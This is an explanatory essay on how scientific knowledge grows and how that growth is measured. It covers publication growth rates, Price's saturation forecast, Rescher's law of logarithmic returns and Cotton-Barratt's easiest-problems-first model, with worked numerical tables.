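# How scientific knowledge grows, and forecasts of discovery sped up by AI

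## What does it mean to say that scientific knowledge grows?

The growth of scientific knowledge is the increase, over years or centuries, in what people understand about the world as a result of research. Philosophers have argued about it since the seventeenth century, and since the 1960s statisticians and historians have tried to fit a curve to it, without agreeing on which curve. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) dates the first appearance in the academic literature of the idea that knowledge grows exponentially to 1961. By 1962 the Nobel laureate Fritz Lipmann was objecting that human minds are too limited for such growth. The question has become more pressing because some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to produce a century's worth of discovery in a decade. Nobody can test that claim without first deciding what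 to measure as the amount of discovery.

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Research effort is what goes into science: researchers, their working time, money, equipment and, lately, the labour of AI systems. Output is the countable results, such as papers, patents, proofs and approved drugs. Knowledge is what people understand as a result, and counting effort or output doesn't measure it directly. Most studies of the growth of science have counted publications, a measure of output, with the number of researchers, a measure of effort, as an alternative, according to *Growth rates of modern science* (2020).

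The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) similarly separates cognitive progress, meaning an advance in knowledge itself, from better funding, training and instruments, which promote it but aren't part of it. Publication counts also fail as a definition of progress because they don't depend on what the papers contain, so a paper that moves a whole field in the wrong direction still adds to the total.

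### Drug research as an example

Member firms of PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, spent about $5 billion on research and development in 1980, $38 billion in 2000 and $83 billion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. These figures come from *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* by the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress. Spending doubled just over four times in 39 years, growing by about 7.5% a year.

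The number of new drugs introduced each year was broadly flat from the 1950s to the 2010s, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. *When Quality Beats Quantity* reports that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall over the whole period. Annual approvals then rose to an average of 38 from 2010 to 2019, about 60% more than in the decade before.

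The Congressional Budget Office warns that the number of drug approvals is an imperfect measure even of output, because it doesn't reflect how much better a drug is than existing treatments or how many patients it could help. Approvals also lag spending by a decade or more. In the 2000s, approvals fell while spending rose, and people worried that the industry was becoming less productive. Approvals began to rise again around 2012, after several years of flat spending.

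The closest thing to a record of how many diseases are understood is probably OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and inherited conditions that the geneticist Victor McKusick first published in 1966. In *Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM®)*, Hamosh, Amberger and colleagues (2021) list 2,346 conditions with a known molecular basis in July 2008 and 6,037 in April 2021, a gain of about 290 a year. In *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes*, Hamosh (2026) put the catalogue's growth at about 250 new phenotypes (recognisable disorders or traits) a year.

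Spending grew exponentially, the yearly number of new drugs stayed flat for decades, and a rough proxy for knowledge rose at a more or less steady pace. The comparison is loose because much of the spending goes toward testing treatments rather than finding the genes behind rare conditions. Businesses spent $116 billion on drug research in 2022, and about two-thirds of that went to clinical trials and related development, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH and Changes in the FDA's...* (2025), a letter to members of Congress.

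OMIM's total still has the problems of a count. Finding the gene is an early step. Researchers then have to work out what the normal protein or RNA does, what the mutation does to it, and how the damage affects an organ and the whole body, and Hamosh says this will not all happen in one paper. The total also depends on filing rules. OMIM gives nearly identical diseases separate entries if different genes cause them, so the Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a family of connective-tissue disorders, have 23. Some of the rise since 2008 may come from refiling, since entries that combined a gene with its condition fell from 384 to 27 over the same years.

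The philosopher Rescher (2006), in *Epistemetrics*, raises a more basic objection to counting. He calls a head count of items of information pointless because one item can contain many others. Someone who knows a general law, for example, can infer endless instances of it. He therefore separates information from knowledge. But anyone who wants to plot the growth of knowledge has to count something, and the shape of the curve depends largely on what they count. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (Zhang, 2022) compares several measures that people have used to stand for knowledge. The number of papers grows nearly exponentially, the number of new phrases in paper titles grows roughly linearly, and the number of English Wikipedia articles has grown slightly slower than linearly since 2006.

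### The shapes a curve can take

The table gives an invented example of each shape of growth that comes up in these arguments. All five examples start at 10, and *t* is the number of periods (such as years or decades) that have passed.

| Curve | Formula | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 10*t* | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential | 10 × 2^*t* | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
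| Logistic | 100 / (1 + 9 × 3^−*t*) | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 96 |
| Logarithmic | 10 + 10 log₂(*t* + 1) | 10 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Faster than exponential | 60 / (6 − *t*) | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

A linear quantity grows by the same amount in every period, while an exponential one grows by the same percentage, so the time it takes to double (its doubling time) is constant. A logistic curve begins much like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, which is 100 in this example. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling but keeps slowing: here it takes one period to gain the first 10, two more to gain the next 10, and four more to gain the 10 after that. On a faster-than-exponential curve, the percentage growth rate itself rises, in this case from 20% in the first period to 100% in the fifth. This curve reaches infinity at period 6, which no real quantity can do, so anyone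 who fits such a curve to data should also explain why growth would eventually depart from it.

Any measure with a maximum must eventually flatten. The Genome Sequencing Program Coordinating Center's *Mendelian Traits by the Numbers* reports a known gene for 5,908 of 8,705 single-gene conditions in April 2022, or 68%, and that share can't pass 100%. The limit on the number of explained conditions is less fixed, because researchers can add new conditions to the catalogue. Between 2008 and 2021, they added conditions nearly as fast as they explained them. In OMIM's figures for that period, the number of explained conditions rose by 3,691, while the number of unexplained or merely suspected ones fell only from 3,709 to 3,289.

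Exponential and linear growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows 4% a year reaches 121.7 after five years, while one that gains 4 a year reaches 120. Ordinary measurement error would hide the gap. After fifty years, the figures are 711 and 300.

It also matters whether a curve shows a yearly amount or a running total. If regulators approve 38 new drugs every year, the yearly figure is flat, while the total ever approved rises in a straight line. People can therefore describe the same approvals as "stagnation" or "steady progress".

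### Against time or against effort

Unlike the curves above, which all plot change over time, a returns curve shows how knowledge rises with research effort, regardless of how long that effort takes. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this subject.

Suppose returns to research are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort (all the research ever done up to a given date) adds the same amount of knowledge, say 10 units. If *C* is cumulative effort relative to its starting level and *K* is knowledge, which starts at 100 units, then *K* = 100 + 10 log₂ *C*. This looks discouraging, because the first 10 units take as much new research as was done before the starting date, and each further 10 units take twice as much as the 10 before.

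Now let effort grow by 4% a year, which doubles it about every 17.7 years.

| Year | Cumulative effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 17.7 | 2 | 110 |
| 35.3 | 4 | 120 |
| 53.0 | 8 | 130 |
| 70.7 | 16 | 140 |

Knowledge rises in a straight line, by about 0.57 units a year, because effort after *t* years is 1.04^*t*, and the logarithm of 1.04^*t* is *t* times the logarithm of 1.04. Returns to effort can therefore be logarithmic while knowledge grows steadily. Rescher argues for a law of logarithmic returns and devotes part of his next chapter to the linear growth of knowledge without contradicting himself.

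The straight line lasts only as long as effort keeps growing. If yearly effort has risen 4% a year for a very long time, the cumulative total equals about 26 years of work at today's rate. If yearly effort then stays at today's level, the next doubling of the total takes 26 years instead of 17.7, the one after that takes 52, and the next 104. Knowledge grows more slowly each year, even though the returns curve has not changed. If effort instead grew at 8% a year, the line would end up nearly twice as steep.

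A straight line in the historical record is therefore not enough to identify the returns curve behind it. Constant yearly effort would also produce a straight line if every unit of effort added the same amount of knowledge. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts if yearly effort doubles overnight and then carries on as before. With constant effort and proportional returns, the pace of progress doubles permanently. With logarithmic returns and 4% growth in effort, the doubling eventually adds 10 units, equal to 17.7 years of ordinary progress, and then the old pace resumes. Choosing between the explanations requires measuring effort as well as results.

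Doing so takes a long time because results lag behind research. The Congressional Budget Office modelled a permanent 10% cut in the money that the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, gives to outside scientists for research that precedes clinical trials. It estimated that 4.5% fewer new drugs would eventually reach the market, with a loss of one drug in the first decade, nine in the second and twenty in the third. Someone who looked only at approvals in the first ten years would conclude that the money hardly mattered. When asked about a cut of 35% to 38%, the office said it had not yet assessed whether evidence from past funding changes could be applied to a cut that large.

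### Knowledge that accumulates and understanding that changes

The discussion so far treats knowledge as something that accumulates. In 1936 the historian George Sarton called the acquisition of positive knowledge the only truly cumulative human activity. Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend attacked this view in the 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they shared the view that science often rejects or reinterprets its earlier results instead of building on them. Astronomers, for example, abandoned Ptolemy's Earth-centred system for that of Copernicus. Kuhn added that a new theory can leave behind problems that the old one had solved, because they no longer make sense in the new terms. Philosophers call these Kuhn-losses.

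Adding a true fact to a theory can make it worse. In the encyclopedia's example, a theory holds that the number of planets is 9 or 20. Someone then learns, correctly, that the number is 8 or 20. Together, these imply that there are 20 planets, which is further from the truth (8) than the original theory was.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as scientific progress. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. Finnur Dellsén holds that it progresses when understanding increases, meaning that people can better grasp how to explain and predict things correctly. On his view, a list of chance correlations would add to knowledge without adding to understanding. Bird replies that astronomers who catalogue stars are surely making progress, and that the discovery of X-rays in 1895 was progress before anyone had fitted them into a pattern of causes. Both views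 seem partly right, and a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. But the forecaster does need to state whether a forecast is about knowledge or understanding, since the two can grow at different speeds and only knowledge grows reliably.

Medical genetics has grown both by adding facts and by revising the ideas behind them. The gene catalogue gets longer every year, and a forecast that extends its trend by five years is fairly safe. The underlying ideas have also changed. Hamosh and colleagues write that fifty years ago, most researchers thought one gene encoded one protein or one phenotype. But more than a third of the genes known to cause disease cause more than one condition. A forecast from the early 1970s of how many inherited diseases researchers would "understand" by 2021 would have measured progress in a unit that later research undermined.

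### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a statement of what will happen and by when, made before the outcome is known and ideally with a probability. A resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 44 new drugs a year under current law, or about 1,300 over thirty years, which can be checked against approval records. Zhang predicted that English Wikipedia would have 7,478,255 articles in January 2026, which anyone could check.

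Both are forecasts of output, because forecasts of output are easy to check. "Scientists will understand Alzheimer's disease by 2040" is closer to what most people care about, but nobody could score it as written. A forecaster could instead predict that a drug that halves the rate of decline will be approved by then, or that a named panel of neurologists will judge the disease to be understood. Either change would make the forecast testable but would slightly change the question, since a drug might work for reasons that no one understands, and a panel might be wrong.

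A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things called 70% likely come true. Measuring calibration takes more than one forecast, and each must state a probability, so the forecast of 44 drugs a year can't be counted. A forecaster can be well calibrated without having insight. About 12% of drugs that enter clinical trials eventually win approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so a forecaster who gave every such drug a 12% chance would be very well calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

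## How fast has the scientific literature grown?

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the speed of human progress using coal. He estimated that the useful power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines came to draw three or four times as much power from each ton. As a check, he started with the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer and halved it for each decade back to 1835. This gave 234 horsepower, which he thought was close enough.

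Adams then applied the same ten-year doubling to science, though he had no counts of scientific work. His closest evidence was an impression that the number of people studying natural forces had grown from "a few scores or hundreds" in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and said that the choice mattered little. He also doubted that the pace could last, since even mathematics would soon fail if science kept doubling its complexities every decade. Still, ten years was close to the doubling time that Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, found when he counted papers half a century later.

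### Price's counts

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, added up the entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises physics papers, from January 1900 onwards. Between 1920 and 1937, the running total closely followed an exponential curve, doubling every ten or eleven years. The world wars slowed its growth because they prevented more papers than wartime work inspired.

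He also counted papers in one specialty, the theory of determinants and matrices (a branch of algebra), and found a different pattern. Up to about 1880 the total followed the formula *e*^(*n*/17), where *n* is the number of years since 1760, so it doubled every 11.8 years. After 1880 the yearly number of papers stopped rising, so the total grew linearly. The formula puts the total in 1880 at about 1,160 papers, with nearly 70 new ones a year. At that rate the total would have reached about 6,000 by 1950, compared with more than 70,000 if exponential growth had continued.

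Price's explanation was that a field grows exponentially while researchers are exploring new territory, because each discovery attracts more people. Once the research front moves elsewhere, a roughly constant number of specialists stay to consolidate the findings, and growth becomes linear. If he was right, physics as a whole could keep growing exponentially while growth in its older specialties became linear one after another, provided new specialties kept opening. He also admitted that the change might partly be an artefact of drawing a boundary around a field.

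### The saturation forecast

In 1951 Price expected the number of research physicists to almost quadruple within twenty years if nothing disturbed the trend. By 1963 he was arguing that such growth had to end. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 reissue of his 1963 book, he estimated that science had grown by five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) in three centuries. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, that two more orders of magnitude would require two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He concluded that "scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant". A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at 10 to 15 years per doubling, so growth from 1963 would reach that point between about 2030 and 2063.

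Money would run out sooner. Research already took about 2% of America's national product, according to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books. Price calculated that the number of good scientists rises only with the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research rises with the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore require nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money, which is more than the entire national product.

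Price expected the exponential growth to level off into a logistic curve, but according to the review, he allowed for other endings too. The curve might swing up and down as it neared its ceiling, or a new phase of growth might begin from the old ceiling, as happened with the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes him as saying only that it was "just possible" that the slowdown had already begun. The 1963 forecast is hard to score because almost any later curve would match one of these endings.

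Two years later, in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) was more definite. He wrote that scientific manpower and literature in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling further and further behind the old trend since about 1950. He argued that the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times, whatever the ceiling. This holds for a logistic curve, which takes about three of its original doubling times to climb from a quarter of the ceiling to three quarters. Three doublings of 10 to 15 years, counted from 1950, put the "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern between 1980 and 1995. He limited this to the most developed countries and thought that newer scientific nations could keep the world total doubling at its usual rate.

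The physicist David Goodstein thought events had proved Price right. In *The Big Crunch* (1994), he extended Price's line for scientific journals to the year 2000 and got one million, when only about 40,000 existed. But this comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because Price's line counted all the journals ever founded, while the 40,000 were only those still being published. Price himself had pointed out that many journals soon stop publishing.

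Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an excerpt published by Digital Scholarship, concluded that the number of scientific publications was still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Counts pooled from four large databases support this conclusion. In those counts, the world's total grew by 5.08% a year from 1952 to 2018, and an exponential curve fits the long series better than a logistic one. At that rate, the total was about 15 times as large in 2018 as in 1963. Price had ruled out growth of two orders of magnitude for science, and the literature has already grown by more than one.

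The evidence for individual countries is mixed. Britain's total grew by 6.80% a year until 1959, by 8.65% between 1959 and 1983, and then by 6.42%, which still doubles it every 11 years. That growth does not fit the forecast of saturation by 1995. American doctorates fit it better. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, found that the number awarded each year grew exponentially until 1971 and then began to level off, while growth in China made up the difference. Across the five countries he studied, doctorates have doubled about every 18 years since 1961, compared with the 15 years Price found for scientists. Gastfriend had to extrapolate much of the early data outside the United States, but those numbers were small.

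Price's forecast was therefore good for the newer scientific nations but poor for the literature of at least one old one. He was surely right that the number of scientists can't outgrow the population forever. The weak part of his forecast was the date, which he derived from a slowdown that was only about fifteen years old.

### Modern estimates

Price's successors had far more data but still no database of every paper ever published. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz counted references instead. They took the 756 million references in 38.5 million Web of Science publications from 1980 to 2012 and grouped them by the year the cited work was published, going back to 1650. They then used segmented regression, which divides a timeline into periods, fits a constant growth rate to each, and estimates from the data where one period ends and the next begins.

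Bornmann and Mutz counted references by the year the cited work was published. The number grew by 0.45% a year until 1753, by 2.35% a year from then until 1926, and by 8.13% a year from 1926 to about 2000. When they used only the references in papers from 2012, the growth rate changed in 1739 and 1942 instead, and the last rate rose to 9.20%. They summarised this as three phases, with annual growth of less than 1%, then 2% to 3%, then 8% to 9%. But when they counted the papers in Web of Science directly, from 1980 to 2012, they found growth of only 2.96% a year.

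The pooled estimate combines Web of Science with the databases Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions. Only Dimensions goes back to the seventeenth century, so the statistical model estimates the missing early years for the other three, which makes the early growth rates less certain. From 1670 to 2018, the total number of publications grew by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years.

The growth of all scientific publications combined is described best by four periods with different rates, and poorly by a single rate. The literature grew by 2.87% a year until the early nineteenth century, 5.62% during industrialisation up to about 1882, 3.78% through the depressions and world wars to 1952, and 5.08% since. Adding a fifth period around the Second World War barely changes the overall fit, but it does improve the fit for the physical and technical sciences. Since 1945, those sciences have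 grown by 5.99% a year, compared with 4.79% for the life sciences.

| What researchers counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| References in papers from 1980–2012 | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 8.9 years |
| References in papers from 2012 | 1942–2010 | 9.20% | 7.9 years |
| Papers per year in Web of Science | 1980–2012 | 2.96% | 23.7 years |
| Running total in four databases | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |
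| Running total in four databases | 1670–2018 | 4.10% | 17.3 years |

For the recent period, the 8% to 9% figure is better compared with 5.08% than with 4.10%, which is an average over three and a half centuries. The gap is still large.

Most of the gap between the two methods probably arises because scientists cite old papers less than new ones, so counting references understates past publishing and overstates its growth. Suppose the number of papers grows by 5% a year, and a paper loses 3% of its citations with each extra year of age. The count of references would then grow by about 8.2% a year (1.05 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.082). A decline in citations of 3% to 4% a year would be enough to reconcile the two methods. Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge that ageing inflates their figure. Gastfriend's essay repeats the nine-year doubling without that caveat, but nine years shouldn't be taken as the doubling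 time of the literature itself.

Few people have had time to cite the newest papers, so references appear to collapse after 2000 in one analysis and after 2010 in the other. Ageing can't explain why references grew more slowly than the databases in the nineteenth century. One possible reason is that the databases list fewer of the earliest publications, which would make their later growth look faster.

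Changes in database coverage can also distort a direct count. *Growth rates of modern science* cites work by Michels and Schmoch, who separated the real growth of science from the addition of more journals to the Web of Science index. The number of articles rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008 (3.7% a year), but science itself grew by only 17% (2.0% a year). A selective database will instead understate growth if the literature outside it is expanding faster.

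The pooled figure also has weaknesses. Microsoft Academic found publications by searching publishers' websites, which favours work that is online, and a running total is slow to reflect changes in the number of papers published each year. Growth of 3% to 5% a year, or a doubling every 14 to 24 years, is a fair estimate for recent decades, but the series ends in 2018, before AI writing tools could add to the number of papers.

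### From papers to knowledge

The number of papers published mainly reflects how many people are doing research. In 1951, Price called the growth rate an index of the scientific manpower at work in a field. Fanelli and Larivière later found support for this view in the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998. Scientists' names appeared on more papers over the period, but the number of co-authors rose too. After adjustment for co-authorship, scientists' publication rate had not increased overall and had mostly fallen. The exponential growth in papers therefore seems to come from exponential growth in research effort.

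The same growth explains Price's remark that 80% to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. Gastfriend got 90% for 2012, assuming that people earn a doctorate at 27 and die at 80. This doesn't make the present special, because in any profession that doubles every 15 years or so, a similar share of everyone who has ever belonged to it will be alive. The New York Review of Books pointed out in 1963 that this had been true of science from the beginning.

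Counting papers is also a poor way to compare centuries. For at least the first hundred years of the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's journal, the editor published letters about talks given to the Society's members. Some modern researchers split one study into as many papers as they can. The doubling time also depends on which work people count. Price found that science doubled every 10 to 15 years, but that very good science doubled only about every 20. In 1965, he estimated that 1,000 out of a million scientists would produce half of the papers and perhaps 70% to 80% of the important content.

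The counts also don't measure what scientists discover. Price noticed that outstanding advances by individuals did not visibly change his curves. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, but the total in *Physics Abstracts* doubled at the same rate before and after.

Gastfriend defends treating paper counts as a sign of progress. The number of papers doubled about seven times during the twentieth century, so even if the share of published findings that were replicable had fallen from two-thirds in 1900 to one-third now, that would cancel only one doubling. This argument works for a single fall in standards, but it fails if the value of the average sound paper keeps falling, as it would if returns to research are logarithmic. Knowledge could then be growing linearly while the literature grows exponentially, and a count of papers alone wouldn't reveal it.

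## Does knowledge grow only as the logarithm of effort?

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, Nicholas Rescher argued that scientific knowledge had grown at a constant rate while the scientific enterprise had grown exponentially, as Goudge (1981) reports in *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research*. He concluded that returns to research are logarithmic, so each doubling of cumulative effort brings the same number of major discoveries.

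### Rescher's inference

The argument rests on the observations that the resources going into science have grown exponentially, while first-rate discoveries have arrived at a roughly constant rate. For example, if cumulative effort doubles every 15 years and scientists make four first-rate discoveries a year, each doubling brings 60 discoveries. The arithmetic is sound, so the conclusion depends on whether the two observations are accurate.

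In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher derived the same curve without relying on historical evidence. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defined the significance of new information as the ratio of the amount it adds to the amount already at hand. If all items are the same size, the second counts for half as much as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like a logarithm, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand items and 14.4 after a million. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* notes, this means that knowledge grows linearly when information grows exponentially.

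This version assumes what it sets out to show. It counts a fact as worth less when people learn it later, only because they already have more facts. The review also says that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, but that describes a square root. With a logarithm, doubling knowledge requires squaring the information, for example from a thousand items to a million.

Rescher expected economic limits to stop the growth of resources. He used the law to forecast that science would then slow down forever, with the rate of discovery falling but never reaching zero. He called this "logarithmic retardation". The forecast hasn't had a fair test, because the literature was still growing by about 5% a year in 2018 and research effort probably grew too.

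### Costlier instruments

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher (1996) attributes the rising cost of discovery to equipment. He compares research to exploring a territory whose dimensions are temperature, pressure, particle speed and field strength. People began near the conditions in which they evolved and found what their unaided senses could show them. To find more, they have to create or observe conditions further and further from everyday ones. Rescher borrows the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh. Smaller fish escape, so anyone who studies only his catch gets a wrong idea of life in the sea.

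In this account, each generation of equipment improves on the last by roughly a factor of ten, and scientists eventually exhaust the major findings it makes possible. One of Rescher's examples is the emanation electroscope, which physicists invented around 1900 to measure how quickly a gas loses its radioactivity. Graduate students were training on it by the mid-1930s and college students by 1949. It later began to reach high schools, long after research laboratories had stopped using it.

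The number of major findings would grow roughly as the logarithm of spending if each generation of instruments cost ten times as much as the one before and revealed ten major findings. The first three generations would cost 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 units and yield 30 findings. The fourth would cost 1,000 units and yield only 10 more.

The example works only if findings are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many between 1 and 10 degrees as between 10 and 100. If they were spread evenly along the temperature scale itself, a range ten times as wide would hold ten times as many findings, and returns would be proportional to cost. Rescher believed that phenomena are spread uniformly in nature and not clustered near us, but that doesn't settle whether they are spread evenly across orders of magnitude or along the scale itself.

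### Fewer results at each higher grade

Rescher also argued that the number of results grows more slowly the higher the standard they have to meet. He adopted a rule that the number of really important results is the square root of the total. A literature of one million papers would then contain 1,000 important ones, and it would have to grow to four million papers to contain 2,000. Price had used the same rule for the number of good scientists.

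Replacing the square root with other powers gives looser or stricter grades. The table compares several of these powers with a logarithm, the curve Rescher proposed for first-rate discoveries.

| Grade | Number in 1 million papers | Rise when the total doubles to 2 million | Yearly growth if the total grows by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000,000 | 100% | 5.0% |
| Three-quarters power | 31,623 | 68% | 3.7% |
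| Square root | 1,000 | 41% | 2.5% |
| Fourth root | 32 | 19% | 1.2% |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 6 | 5% | 0.4%, and falling |

The law does not specify the base of the logarithm. Changing the base would change the 6 in the last row but not the percentages beside it.

Every grade except the highest, where Rescher's linear growth appears, still grows exponentially. If "knowledge" means all the important results, it doubles about every 28 years in this example. Two people can therefore accept all of Rescher's rules and still disagree about whether knowledge grows linearly or exponentially, because they mean different grades by "knowledge".

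Rescher called the square-root rule "Rousseau's law", after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, asked other specialists in the measurement of science where Rousseau had stated it. One of them, the mathematician Ronald Rousseau, pointed him to a chapter of *The Social Contract*. Furner found that the philosopher mentions the square root there only as something a critic might propose to ridicule his system, and replies that geometrical precision has no place in moral calculations. Evidence for the rule has to come from counts of actual results.

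### Easiest problems first

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, arrived at the same curve in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). He wanted to know how to set priorities among fields of research, so he built a model of how researchers use up the problems in a field. He learned of Rescher's work only after the model had predicted logarithmic returns.

The model assumes that a field contains many problems, whose difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. It also assumes that harder problems bring no more benefit on average than easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Suppose there are ten problems that take a day each, ten that take 10 days, ten that take 100 days and ten that take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved 10 problems after 10 days of work, 20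 after 110 days, 30 after 1,110 and 40 after 11,110. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort solves ten more problems, so the number solved grows roughly as the logarithm of effort.

One of Cotton-Barratt's examples has 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1, and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before. If researchers solve them in order, the number solved after total effort *R* is log(1 + 0.05*R*) / log 1.05, rounded down, until all 100 are solved.

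| Total effort | Problems solved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 |
| … | … | |
| 500 | 66 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 14 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 6 |

In the middle of the field's life, each doubling of effort solves about 14 more problems, which fits the law. The law fails at the start, when 0.05*R* is small compared with 1 and doubling the effort nearly doubles the number of problems solved. It also fails at the end, because no problems are left after an effort of about 2,600. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to depart from the law at the start and the end as well.

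Researchers don't know in advance how hard each problem is, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing about difficulty and work on every unsolved problem at once. Under a strict logarithm, the return on further work would halve as effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. With 100 problems, it falls by a factor of only about 1.4, because the effort concentrates on fewer and fewer problems. With 200 problems, which cover more orders of magnitude of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this departure from the logarithm matters much in practice, since work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers.

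The order of work therefore matters less than the spread of difficulties. Logarithmic growth depends on there being about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty as at the next. Suppose instead there are 10 one-day problems, 100 ten-day problems and 1,000 hundred-day problems. Solving them from easiest to hardest takes 10 days for the first 10, 1,010 days for the first 110, and 101,010 days for all 1,110. A hundredfold increase in effort solves roughly ten times as many problems, so the number solved grows roughly as the square root of effort. If effort grew exponentially, the number of solved problems would too, at half the rate. Cotton-Barratt argues that his assumptions are plausible for many fields, but he has no count of problems by difficulty, and it's hard to see how anyone could make one for unsolved problems.

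### A year's extra money for medicine

Cotton-Barratt uses the law to estimate the value of research. Suppose resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade, or 0.6 months a year. If returns are logarithmic, every 3% increase in the total resources ever spent adds 0.6 months. A doubling, which takes about 23 years at that rate, adds 14 months.

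After a long period of 3% annual growth, cumulative spending equals about 34 years of spending at the current level. One extra year's worth of money would raise that total by about 3% and put progress a year ahead of schedule. After 23 years, the total without the extra money has doubled, so the same extra money raises it by only 1.5% and the lead shrinks to half a year. On this view, most of the value of extra research lies in getting results sooner, because somebody would have found them eventually.

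Cotton-Barratt offers these figures only as an example. The figures are also based on the assumption that research produced the whole gain in healthy life, though some of it surely comes from other things, such as higher incomes.

### Nineteenth-century mathematics and physics

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He compared the number of first-rate contributors to each discipline with the total number of contributors. The logarithm fitted except in the disciplines' early phases, when a square root seemed to fit better. If a discipline grows from 100 contributors to 10,000, the square root implies ten times as many first-rate contributors, while a simple logarithm implies only twice as many.

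The early square-root growth agrees with Cotton-Barratt's expectation that knowledge in young fields grows faster than logarithmically. Mathematics and physics also behaved alike, which counts against Rescher's explanation, the need for costly instruments, as the general cause of diminishing returns, since mathematicians had little use for them. Cotton-Barratt thought that Rescher's explanation applied only in fairly restricted domains. Cotton-Barratt's own explanation, that researchers start with the easy problems, can cover both disciplines.

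The support for the law is limited, though. The ratio of growth in first-rate contributors to growth in manpower (on a logarithmic scale) fluctuated strongly instead of staying constant, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles. He found diminishing returns when he counted eminent people, but constant or increasing returns when he counted mathematicians' new formulas, theorems and axioms. Counting contributors treats someone with one great theorem the same as someone with ten, and Cotton-Barratt, who cites the study in support of his law, says it's unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress.

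### Who decides what is first-rate?

Rescher measured a finding's importance by how much space it would get in a well-organised account of its subject and, roughly, by how often people would cite it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that frequent use doesn't make a tool important, since a rarely used tool may be the only one that can do its job. Authors may also cite someone they consider a charlatan at length to discredit a fad. Rescher could reply that he means citations in an ideal account, free of fads and repetition. But whoever decides what goes into that account has already judged what is important, and no data could then show the judgement to be wrong.

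A further problem for the law is that lists of great discoveries have limited space. A textbook has only so many pages, and the Nobel committee awards at most one prize in physics a year, so such lists will show a roughly constant rate of great discoveries even if the true rate changes. Suppose the number of discoveries as good as those of 1900 had grown by 1% a year. There would have been 2.7 times as many in 2000, but a list with the same number of places for each year would have missed the whole increase. Rescher would then have found that knowledge grew as the logarithm of effort when it actually grew faster.

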